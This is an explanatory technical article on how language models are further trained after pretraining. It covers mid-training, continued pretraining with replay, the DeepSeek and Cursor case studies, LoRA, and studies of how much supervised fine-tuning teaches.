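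A short run still measures only the data's effect before post-training, so it can miss a benefit that appears later. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with and without science data, and the two versions had almost the same average score, 21.1 and 21.3. After identical reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the version with science data scored 28.8 and the other 25.9.

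### What mid-training added in PRISM

Runwal and colleagues took seven base models from four families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and trained each on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science reasoning and chat. By the definition used here, this was continued pretraining because the models were already finished, but the data and training objective were typical of mid-training.

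All seven models improved in mathematics and coding. *PRISM* reports gains of 15 to 40 points in mathematics and 5 to 12 in code. Its lay summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives lower maximums of 30 and 10, but the paper's ranges match its detailed results better. For example, Granite-3.3's mathematics average rose from 9.0 to 48.8, and its coding average from 2.1 to 10.6.

Such large gains from so little data suggest that the models already had some of the ability but had not been using it. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports that, on a sample of competition problems, Granite-3.3's answers grew from an average of 120 tokens before mid-training to 2,254 afterwards, while the share it solved rose from 16.9% to 75.5%. The model had learned, among other things, to write out its reasoning. Nemotron-H, an Nvidia model that already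 solved 66.6% of these problems, fell to 61.6% after mid-training, although it improved on the paper's main mathematics tests.

The choice of data determined which skills improved. When mathematics was the only specialist subject in the data, Granite-3.3's mathematics average rose to 36.4, but its coding average rose by less than a point. Adding code raised the coding average by about 8 points and also improved mathematics. The amount of data mattered less. A smaller Granite model gained 13.9 points in mathematics from the first 10.5 billion tokens and only 2.2 more from the next 21 billion, while its coding average fell from 9.6 to 7.6.

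### Effects on later reinforcement learning

*PRISM*'s most important finding is that reinforcement learning gave better results when models were mid-trained first. Runwal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to mid-trained models and, for comparison, directly to four of the base models. The base models improved somewhat on easier mathematics, but three of the four stayed near zero on AIME. Granite-3.3 ended about 37 points lower in mathematics and 14 lower in code than it did when mid-trained first.

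The table shows the average across mathematics, code and science, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code in every case.

| Model | Base | Mid-training without science | Then RL | Mid-training with science | Then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.3 | 25.9 | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Granite-3.3 8B | 11.2 | 24.9 | 36.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 18.5 | 31.5 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

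Mid-training contributed more than reinforcement learning in most of these runs, and the choice of data mattered more in mid-training. Adding science data to mid-training raised the final average by 3 to 6 points, while adding it to reinforcement learning usually changed the average by less than 2. The figures after reinforcement learning are probably a little high, because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. In the paper, 29 to 42 points are the final averages, although IBM Research describes them as the lead over models that had only reinforcement learning.

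Mid-training also changed the weights far more than reinforcement learning did. It changed more than 90% of Granite-3.3's weights by at least 1%, whereas reinforcement learning changed about 4% of them by that much. The total distance the weights moved was about 580 times as large in mid-training. Reinforcement learning moved the weights about as far whether it started from the base model or the mid-trained model, but the results were much worse from the base model. This fits the idea that mid-training puts the model in a state where small adjustments can help, but Runwal and colleagues say the cause remains to be established.

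*PRISM* does not show whether mid-training is a better use of computation, because the mid-trained models had more training. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, addressed this by varying each stage separately with a fixed budget. They used models of 100 million parameters and artificial word problems whose difficulty depends on the number of arithmetic operations. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, while mid-training and reinforcement learning both used problems with 11 to 14.

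To compare compute use, the researchers counted each problem in reinforcement learning, with six attempts of up to 2,048 tokens, as equivalent to 20,480 tokens of mid-training. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, a model did best on its first attempt when 80% of the compute budget went to mid-training and 20% to reinforcement learning. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, harder than any in training, models did better when 80% went to reinforcement learning. Combining mid-training with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these problems.

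Pretraining set a limit on both. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. Reinforcement learning could carry the model's skills over to that context, even for problems with 20 operations, when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0.1% or zero. The models were tiny and the problems artificial, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the experiment shows that mid-training can be worth the computation it uses, even when that computation could have gone to reinforcement learning.

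### When mid-training fails or does harm

Mid-training helps very little when its data doesn't match the subject of the later fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* tested five kinds of mid-training data on models with up to 1 billion parameters and measured the loss after fine-tuning on four tasks. For the largest model, mid-training on code lowered the loss on Python from 2.174 to 1.888, while the other four kinds of data each changed it by at most 0.001. General instruction data barely helped on any of the four tasks.

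Starting late with too much specialist data can also do harm. In the same study, a mixture with 80% code gave the best results on code when it began early in training, but did much worse than a 10% mixture when it began after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens. The researchers think the model had become less able to adapt. The learning rate could also explain the result, because it followed a cosine schedule and was low by then. Keeping some general text limits forgetting, and it gave better results than switching entirely to specialist data. However, the switch came much later in training than the mixture did, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing.

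Even a careful mixture can weaken other skills. *PRISM* reports such losses in its detailed results, although its lay summary says that mid-training preserved everything the models already knew. Granite-3.3's average on a general set of six tests hardly changed, because a gain of 18 points on GSM8K offset losses of about 5 points each on HellaSwag, TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions), and Winogrande (which tests everyday reasoning about what a pronoun refers to). The largest model, Mistral Small, lost more than 5 points on the six-test average.

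## Continued pretraining of an existing model

Mid-training brings in new data around the time the learning rate starts to fall, while continued pretraining starts from a finished model, after that decay has ended. If the developer keeps the low final rate, the model adapts slowly to new text, but raising the rate to speed up learning makes the model lose some of what it learned earlier.

### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

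The usual remedy for slow learning is to repeat the original schedule. The developer re-warms the learning rate, raising it over a short period to about its old peak, and then re-decays it. With a cosine schedule, the rate during the decay is

learning rate = low + ½ × (high − low) × (1 + cos πf)

where f is the fraction of the decay already completed. If the high value is 0.0003 and the low value 0.00003, the rate halfway through is 0.000165, which is also its average over the whole decay. The average rate is therefore 5.5 times the old final one.

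Larger steps make forgetting worse, because the loss counts only the text in the current batch. If some change to the weights improves predictions of German and spoils predictions of English, a run on German text alone will make that change. Replay prevents this by mixing some of the original data into the new:

loss = (1 − r) × loss on new text + r × loss on old text

Here r is the share of replayed tokens. If r is 0.05, a run of 300 billion tokens has 285 billion new tokens and 15 billion old ones. A change that damages the old abilities raises the loss on the replayed tokens, so training tends to avoid it.

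Replay is harder for a company that builds on someone else's model. Many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data, so the company has to substitute similar text.

### The 2024 experiments

*Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) studied re-warming on a model with 410 million parameters. In a larger follow-up, *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues combined re-warming with replay and compared the result with full retraining.

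They first pretrained models of 405 million and about 10 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, an English collection from 2020. They then continued training on 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 2023 collection from similar English sources. In a harder test, they continued training the smaller model on 200 billion tokens of German web text instead. For comparison, they trained other models from random weights on the old and new data together.

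Without replay, models learned the new text better when the learning rate was re-warmed and re-decayed than when it stayed constant at the low or the high rate. A higher peak rate led to more learning but also more forgetting. The length of the warm-up made no lasting difference.

The table shows the smaller model's final losses on unseen text. In the runs with replay, old tokens replaced new ones, so the amount of computation stayed the same.

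| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on the new data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, then SlimPajama | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.47 |
| Pile, then SlimPajama with 5% replay | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.37 |
| Pile and SlimPajama together, from random weights | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.35 |
| Pile, then German | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| Pile, then German with 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Pile and German together, from random weights | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

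Before the switch, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. Training on German alone raised it to 3.56, which makes the perplexity about four times as high. Replaying 1% old data lowered the Pile loss to 2.83, undoing more than half of the increase, and raised the German loss by only 0.01. Further replay reduced the Pile loss more slowly and raised the German loss more. At 50% replay, the Pile loss was 2.24 and the German loss had risen to 1.22.

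The larger model gave much the same result on SlimPajama. With 5% replay its average loss was 1.89, compared with 1.87 for full retraining.

Continuing on SlimPajama took half the tokens of full retraining, but only because the model had already been trained on the first 300 billion. The saving grows with repeated updates. If a developer starts with 300 billion tokens and gathers another 300 billion for each of four updates, retraining on everything each time would take 600, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 billion tokens, or 4.2 trillion in all, while continuing would take 1.2 trillion. The comparisons in the table cover only one update, so they don't show whether small losses would build up over several.

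The match with full retraining also depends on giving the old and new data equal weight in the average. Every continued model in the table did slightly better than the retrained model on the new data and worse on the Pile. Whether a developer would see a gain or a small loss depends on whether they care mainly about the new data or need every old ability.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Ibrahim and colleagues found that re-warming causes some forgetting, and they proposed "infinite" schedules that avoid re-warming. The learning rate stays at a high constant value through each new batch of data, and the developer lowers it only to produce a model for release. By 2026, many developers, including the K2 Team, held the rate constant for most of pretraining anyway. A developer with a checkpoint saved before the rate was lowered can continue from there without re-warming. DeepSeek did this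 in 2024 when it trained an unfinished checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2 on another 6 trillion tokens, with 30% replay, to improve its coding. But the developer then has to repeat everything that followed the checkpoint. Outsiders can continue from such a checkpoint only if the developer publishes it.

*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing old data into the new training can improve results on the new task as well as protect earlier abilities. When no old data is available, averaging in some of the original weights, as in *PRISM*, can partly restore those abilities.

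Researchers also began to judge continued pretraining by how well the model performed after reinforcement learning. Ibrahim and colleagues had tested only base models, and the benchmark scores of their small English models differed so little that they suspected the differences were noise.

### Newer knowledge, specialist subjects and new designs

Developers use continued pretraining to update a model's knowledge, specialise it in a subject, or change how it works internally.

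A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest events its training data covers. Continued pretraining on recent text can move the cutoff forward. Of the experiments above, the SlimPajama one tests this most closely. Training on SlimPajama, the newer collection, with 5% replay lowered the loss on it from 2.70 to 2.51. But SlimPajama is also more thoroughly deduplicated than the Pile, so some of the gain may come from adapting to the collection's different style. A lower loss also doesn't show that the model can answer questions about recent events.

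New data on a specialist subject differs more from the old data, and the German results suggest that training on it needs more replay. Ibrahim and colleagues got poor results when they trained on SlimPajama one domain at a time, and they recommend mixing domains wherever possible.

A developer who changes a model's design can continue pretraining it on the same data as before. The model needs further training to adapt to the new design, and forgetting is less of a risk because the data hasn't changed. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V3.2. For the previous version, V3.1, the company kept DeepSeek-V3's design and used continued pretraining to train the model further on long documents.

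### From DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The learning rate stayed at its peak of 0.00022 until the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, then fell in stages to 0.0000073, a thirtieth of the peak. DeepSeek kept that final rate while extending the context window from 4,000 tokens to 32,000 and then 128,000. Each extension lasted 1,000 steps, or about 63 billion tokens at the stated batch sizes.

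For DeepSeek-V3.1, released in 2025, DeepSeek returned to V3's base model and made both context-extension phases much longer. According to DeepSeek, the phase with a 32,000-token context grew tenfold to 630 billion training tokens, and the phase with a 128,000-token context grew to 209 billion, with additional long documents. In its release note, DeepSeek describes the two phases together as 840 billion tokens of continued pretraining.

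V3.1 was much better than V3-0324, an earlier update, at work that requires tools. Without extended reasoning, it scored 66.0 on SWE-bench Verified, up from 45.4, and 31.3 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, up from 13.3. Its GPQA Diamond score rose from 68.4 to 74.9, but its 2025 AIME score fell from 51.3 to 49.8. DeepSeek credits post-training for the better tool use. Because continued pretraining and post-training both changed the model, it's unclear from the scores how much the 840 billion tokens contributed. V3.1 also added an extended reasoning mode, which roughly matched DeepSeek-R1, the company's separate reasoning model, while answering faster.

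The next step changed the model's attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In V3.1, every token draws on all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that scores each earlier token. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of 131,072 tokens, this reduces the number of token pairs it processes by a factor of about 32. The indexer still scores every pair, but uses much less computation for each one.

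If DeepSeek had switched on an untrained indexer, it would have chosen tokens almost at random. So the company first froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. The aim was to make its scores match the attention that the full model already gave to each token. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

mismatch = Σ pₛ ln(pₛ / qₛ)

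Here pₛ is the share of attention that the full model gives to earlier token s, and qₛ is the share implied by the indexer's scores. If the model divides its attention 0.8 to 0.2 between two tokens and the indexer's scores imply 0.5 for each, the mismatch is about 0.19. It is zero when the two sets of shares are the same.

DeepSeek then turned on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps, or 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned from ordinary next-token loss, while the indexer continued to learn from the mismatch. The data mixture was the same as in V3.1's extension to 128,000 tokens.

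| Model | Starting point | Further training on next-token prediction | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Random weights | 14.8 trillion tokens, then about 126 billion for longer contexts | A general base model |
| V3.1 | V3's base model | 630 billion tokens at 32,000 and 209 billion at 128,000 | More training on long documents |
| V3.2 | The base model of V3.1-Terminus, the last version of V3.1 | 943.7 billion tokens, after 2.1 billion for the indexer alone | Cheaper processing of long texts |

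The effect of this step is easier to isolate than that of V3.1's continued pretraining, because DeepSeek gave the same post-training to V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, an experimental release with the new attention. The two models had similar benchmark results and similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher on an outside test of reasoning over long texts. The continued pretraining had therefore reduced the computation needed to process long texts, with little change in the model's ability.

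The final V3.2 did improve, and DeepSeek says it performs comparably to GPT-5. DeepSeek attributes this to more extensive post-training, which used more than 10% as much computation as pretraining. For the original V3, the figure was about 0.2%.

The learning rate in V3.2's main stage was 0.0000073, the same as V3's final rate, so DeepSeek apparently did not re-warm it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend re-warming for learning new data, but DeepSeek was adapting the model to a new mechanism on familiar data. In their experiments, the low constant rate also caused the least forgetting. DeepSeek doesn't report a re-warmed run for comparison, so a higher rate might have worked as well with fewer tokens.

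Together, the V3.1 and V3.2 steps added about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 12% of V3's original pretraining. Their share of the computation was probably higher, because V3's context extension had taken about five times as many chip-hours per token as the rest of its pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4* didn't continue this series of updates to V3. Its larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than V3, so it can't simply be V3's weights after more training.

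### Composer 2

A company can also continue pretraining another developer's model. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this to build Composer 2, a programming model. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) identifies the base model as Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

Cursor compared three open models before choosing one. It asked them questions about programming libraries, had them reconstruct files after long series of edits, and measured how well they predicted Cursor's private code, which they could not have memorised. Kimi K2.5 did best only on the questions, scoring 83.2% against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than Kimi on the other two tests. Cursor says it chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. It ignored scores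 on agent tasks because reinforcement learning can change them drastically.

Cursor did most of the continued pretraining on a large data mixture, mainly code, in sequences of 32,000 tokens. It then trained the model more briefly on sequences of 256,000 tokens, and briefly applied supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. After that, it ran large-scale reinforcement learning in a copy of the environment where customers would use the model.

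| Test, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 |

These gains come from all the stages combined, and the largest is on Cursor's own benchmark, which is drawn from its engineers' work. The last row may overstate the improvement, since Kimi's developer reports a score of 73.0 on that test and Cursor says the two models perform similarly on it.

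To test whether the continued pretraining mattered, Cursor made three versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The lower a version's loss on Cursor's code before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterwards. This agrees with the *PRISM* results and is good evidence that continued pretraining helped. However, the experiment covered only three versions of one model, and it doesn't show how much of Composer 2's gain came from continued pretraining.

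### Inferring the history of closed models

DeepSeek and Cursor disclosed which models they started from. For closed models, outsiders often have to guess. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, uses knowledge cutoffs and prices as clues. The group considers a reasoning model very unlikely to come from a base model with a different cutoff, and it uses price to estimate size because larger models cost more to run.

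A model's knowledge cutoff and price don't reliably show whether it came from a new pretraining run. Continued pretraining can move the cutoff without a new run, and two separate runs can use data collected up to the same date. Prices also depend on hardware, context length and the company's margin. DeepSeek-V3.2 has nearly the same number of weights as V3.1 but is much cheaper to run on long texts.

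A more detailed method tests knowledge month by month. The tester asks each model for the dates of many events, such as the deaths of well-known people, and plots the share of correct answers for each month. The curve usually slopes down gradually towards the cutoff because the most recent events have had the least coverage. People keep writing about an event long after it happens. If the developer later added newer text, the curve may dip near the original cutoff and rise again.

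Outsiders who ran this test on OpenAI's models found a dip in late 2023, around when GPT-4o's knowledge ends, in GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but not in GPT-5.2. The most likely explanation is that the first three share GPT-4o's pretraining run, with newer text added later, and that GPT-5.2 comes from a different run.

The test detects shared data rather than shared weights, so similar curves are weaker evidence of a shared run than they look. A new model trained from random weights on the same old collection and later additions could have much the same curve. Different curves aren't conclusive either. Post-training affects whether a model will commit to a date or admit that it doesn't know, and a model may have learned about a recent event but still answer as if it hadn't happened yet. GPT-5.2 did badly on events from mid-2024 to mid-2025, although OpenAI gives its cutoff as August 2025. It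 may have learned little from that period, or the questions may have failed to draw out what it knew.

The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, is also weak evidence of whether a model continues from an earlier one or comes from a new run. Developers often keep the same tokeniser for several generations of models, and they can change it without starting a new run. DeepSeek, for example, updated its tokeniser settings for V3.1 while continuing from V3.

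If several clues agree, two models likely share a pretraining run, but the agreement is little evidence of how much training came afterwards. Testers could check how reliable the monthly curves are on models with a known history, such as DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1. Developers can provide better evidence by publishing losses, as Pachocki did for OpenAI. Products built on the same unchanged base model have the same pretraining loss, so losses can help check guesses about models such as GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

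## Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a model responds to a request, whereas continued pretraining changes which texts it predicts well. A useful SFT run can take less than an hour. Researchers disagree about how much a model learns from SFT and how much it only starts to use what it had already learned.

### The objective

SFT computes the next-token loss only on the response tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this is because the model needs to learn to answer questions, not predict them. Including the prompt tokens in the loss would waste some of the training signal and could lead the model to memorise prompts.

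For example, the prompt might be "Name the capital of Peru." and the response "Lima." The response might be three tokens: the name, the full stop and an end marker. A base model could give "Lima" a low probability, because in ordinary text the prompt might be followed by another quiz question. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Counts towards the loss | Probability before SFT | Probability after SFT |
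|---|---|---|---|
| Each prompt token | No | – | – |
| Lima | Yes | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Full stop | Yes | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| End marker | Yes | 0.10 | 0.98 |

The loss before training is (3.00 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3 ≈ 2.00, and afterwards it is about 0.06. The model still reads the prompt, so it learns to write "Lima" after this question rather than everywhere, and it also learns to stop after the answer. In longer conversations, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) includes all the assistant's turns in the loss and none of the user's.

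During training, the model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated something else. It therefore is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

### Where the examples come from

People wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, but human examples are expensive and aren't always good training data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 human-written solutions to mathematics problems, many of them short or missing steps. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 37.5 to 20.4. Training it instead on short solutions to the same problems written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, raised the score to 40.3. Training on a stronger model's outputs is a form of distillation.

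Rejection sampling lets a model supply its own examples. The model attempts each problem several times, a program or another model checks the attempts, and the developer keeps only those that pass. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. A model that usually fails a problem can therefore still produce a correct example of how to solve it.

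If the model then learned to match the kept attempts perfectly, each correct response would become 1/p times as likely as before (five times in this case), and the model would stop producing wrong ones. Every solution it gave to that problem would still be one it could have written before. Any wider improvement has to come from applying what it has learned to other problems.

Lambert describes DeepSeek-R1's second round of fine-tuning as rejection-sampling SFT. Developers can filter a stronger model's outputs in the same way, as Ren and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B. Checking only the final answer will still let through some bad reasoning that reaches the correct answer by chance.

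O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, describe a variant used at Baseten, a company that trains models for customers. An evaluator grades each draft and explains what is wrong, and a model revises the draft until it passes. This can produce examples even for tasks where every first draft fails. But Baseten judges the finished model by the same evaluation, so a high score is weak evidence of wider improvement.

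### Repeating the process

After fine-tuning, the developer can have the improved model attempt the problems again. Suppose its chance of solving a hard problem has risen from 1% to 5%. The chance of getting at least one correct solution in eight attempts then rises from 8% to 34%, so the next round has examples for problems that produced almost none before. Lambert's outline of modern post-training includes many such rounds, in which a reward model or another language model scores the new responses.

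Each round needs no new human answers and very little computation. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model might make eight attempts of 5,000 tokens at each of 10,000 problems. At two operations per parameter per token, generating the attempts takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Training on one kept attempt per problem takes another 1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The total is less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation the K2 Team used to pretrain a model of that size.

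The gains should shrink if the problems stay the same. The model learns little more from problems it always solves and gets no training examples from those it never solves. To keep improving the model, the developer needs new problems of suitable difficulty and a check that bad answers can't pass.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. For each table of weights W that it adapts, it uses

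W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and α is a constant. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, B and A together have 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288, or about 3% as many. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

LoRA mainly saves memory. *LoRA Without Regret*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports that full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model, because the optimiser stores extra numbers for every weight it trains. LoRA needs only slightly more chips than running the model does. One server can also keep many adapters in memory and serve a differently tuned model to each customer.

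The drawback is that an adapter of rank 64 can change W in only 64 independent directions. This seems to matter very little for ordinary fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and four customer datasets, using 5,000 examples in each run. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of the loss reduction from full fine-tuning. For example, if full fine-tuning lowered the loss from 1.00 to 0.50, LoRA would typically lower it to 0.51. The gap was smaller for larger models.

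Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity, and in some tests when batches were large. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises older results that fit this pattern. On Llama 2 7B, adapters of rank 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank to 256 closed the gap for instruction data but not for continued pretraining.

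A fair comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate. The best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' experiments, and about 33 times in Baseten's. A team that used the same rate for both could wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work.

### A thousand examples

If so few weights and examples are enough, perhaps the model already had the ability. The superficial alignment hypothesis, from a 2023 paper on a model called LIMA, is that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches them which format to use. Two experiments in early 2025 seemed to extend this idea from style to difficult reasoning.

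For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write reasoning and an answer for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars.

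In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of problems and kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed. They then selected clear, carefully checked solutions written by people and models, and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on these problems and solutions.

| Test | s1, before | s1, after | LIMO, before | LIMO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
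| MATH500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (s1) or GPQA (LIMO) | 49.0 | 56.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The two "before" columns differ even though the starting model is the same, so the gains aren't directly comparable. On AIME, Muennighoff and colleagues scored one answer to each of 30 problems, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 answers per problem. The s1 scores also leave out a technique that adds the word "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop reasoning. This makes it reason for longer, and raised its AIME score to 56.7.

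Both teams concluded that fine-tuning had activated an ability their models already had. Only 53.6% of the s1 examples had correct answers, so the model can't have improved simply by learning correct solutions. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a more extreme result, in which 10 examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning. LIMO's best evidence is a comparison with Qwen1.5, an older model of the same size and design but pretrained on less mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, Qwen1.5 scored only 10.0 on AIME.

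However, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been through post-training, so neither experiment shows that the ability came from pretraining alone. The examples also took more work to produce than their number suggests, since stronger models helped choose the questions and wrote many of the solutions. Choosing 1,000 s1 questions at random gave an AIME score of only 36.7.

A thousand examples were enough to train a good reasoning model, but more data can still help. Training on all 59,000 s1 examples gave a score of 53.3 on AIME, compared with 50.0 for 1,000 examples, a difference too small to be meaningful on 30 problems. But a DeepSeek model of similar size fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) also found that the size of the fine-tuning dataset remains important.

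### Does the improvement carry over?

Another influential claim is that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. Ren and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning base models on mathematics and measuring their performance in other subjects. The table shows their results for Qwen3-14B-Base, with about 20,000 examples in each dataset.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
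|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 |
| Mathematics with full reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| The same, with only the final solutions | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| Arithmetic game with full reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 |

In the game Countdown, players combine given numbers to reach a target. It contains almost none of the mathematics needed for AIME, yet training on it nearly tripled the model's AIME score, so the model must have already had the relevant knowledge. The examples added a way of working, which included trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. Whether that counts as a new ability is partly a matter of definition, since the model could have seen people reason this way in its earlier training.

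This worked only with a capable starting model. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the same mathematics data gained little or nothing and kept writing long responses, which suggests that it had copied the style of reasoning without learning to reason.

Training time mattered too. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter model had improved greatly in mathematics but little elsewhere, much as earlier studies had reported. Performance in several other areas dipped early in training and recovered over eight passes. On Baseten's customer tasks, however, training for more than about two passes didn't improve results and weakened the model's ability to follow general instructions.

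Two other studies suggest that the data explains much of the apparent weakness of SFT. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that, with appropriate data, plain SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found that SFT can catch up when the examples cover more of the rarer solution methods. But training on mathematical reasoning also had an unwelcome broad effect, making Ren and colleagues' models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

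### Measuring how much fine-tuning adds

The argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis has been hard to settle because "knowledge" and "capabilities" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length:

C(task, score | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches the score using the model

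The program can contain a prompt, training examples or an adapter. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough for Olmo 3 32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. Without such a program, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs mostly used prompts rather than fine-tuning, which is further evidence that the models already had the ability. The last gains took far more information. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on GSM8K until the programs reached about 6 gigabytes.

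This supports a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a little information brings out much of a model's ability but not its best performance. The measure also excludes running time, so a short program that trained a model against an automatic check for months would count as a small addition, however much the model learned.

### Learning new facts

With facts, it is easier to tell teaching from eliciting, because researchers can test what a model knew beforehand. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times and labelled a fact unknown if it never answered correctly. In fine-tuning, the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, it also gave more wrong answers to other questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

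test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer. If half the set is known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Also learning the unknown half lowers it to 36.4%.

Fine-tuning can still teach new facts if it continues long enough. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't. The model learned about 95% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. This drop did not occur when they trained it only on known facts.

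They then trained only the model's attention layers. The model learned the question-and-answer format but just 1% of the new facts, and it kept nearly all its old knowledge. Learning how to respond is therefore partly separate from learning new facts, and the hypothesis describes learning how to respond much better.

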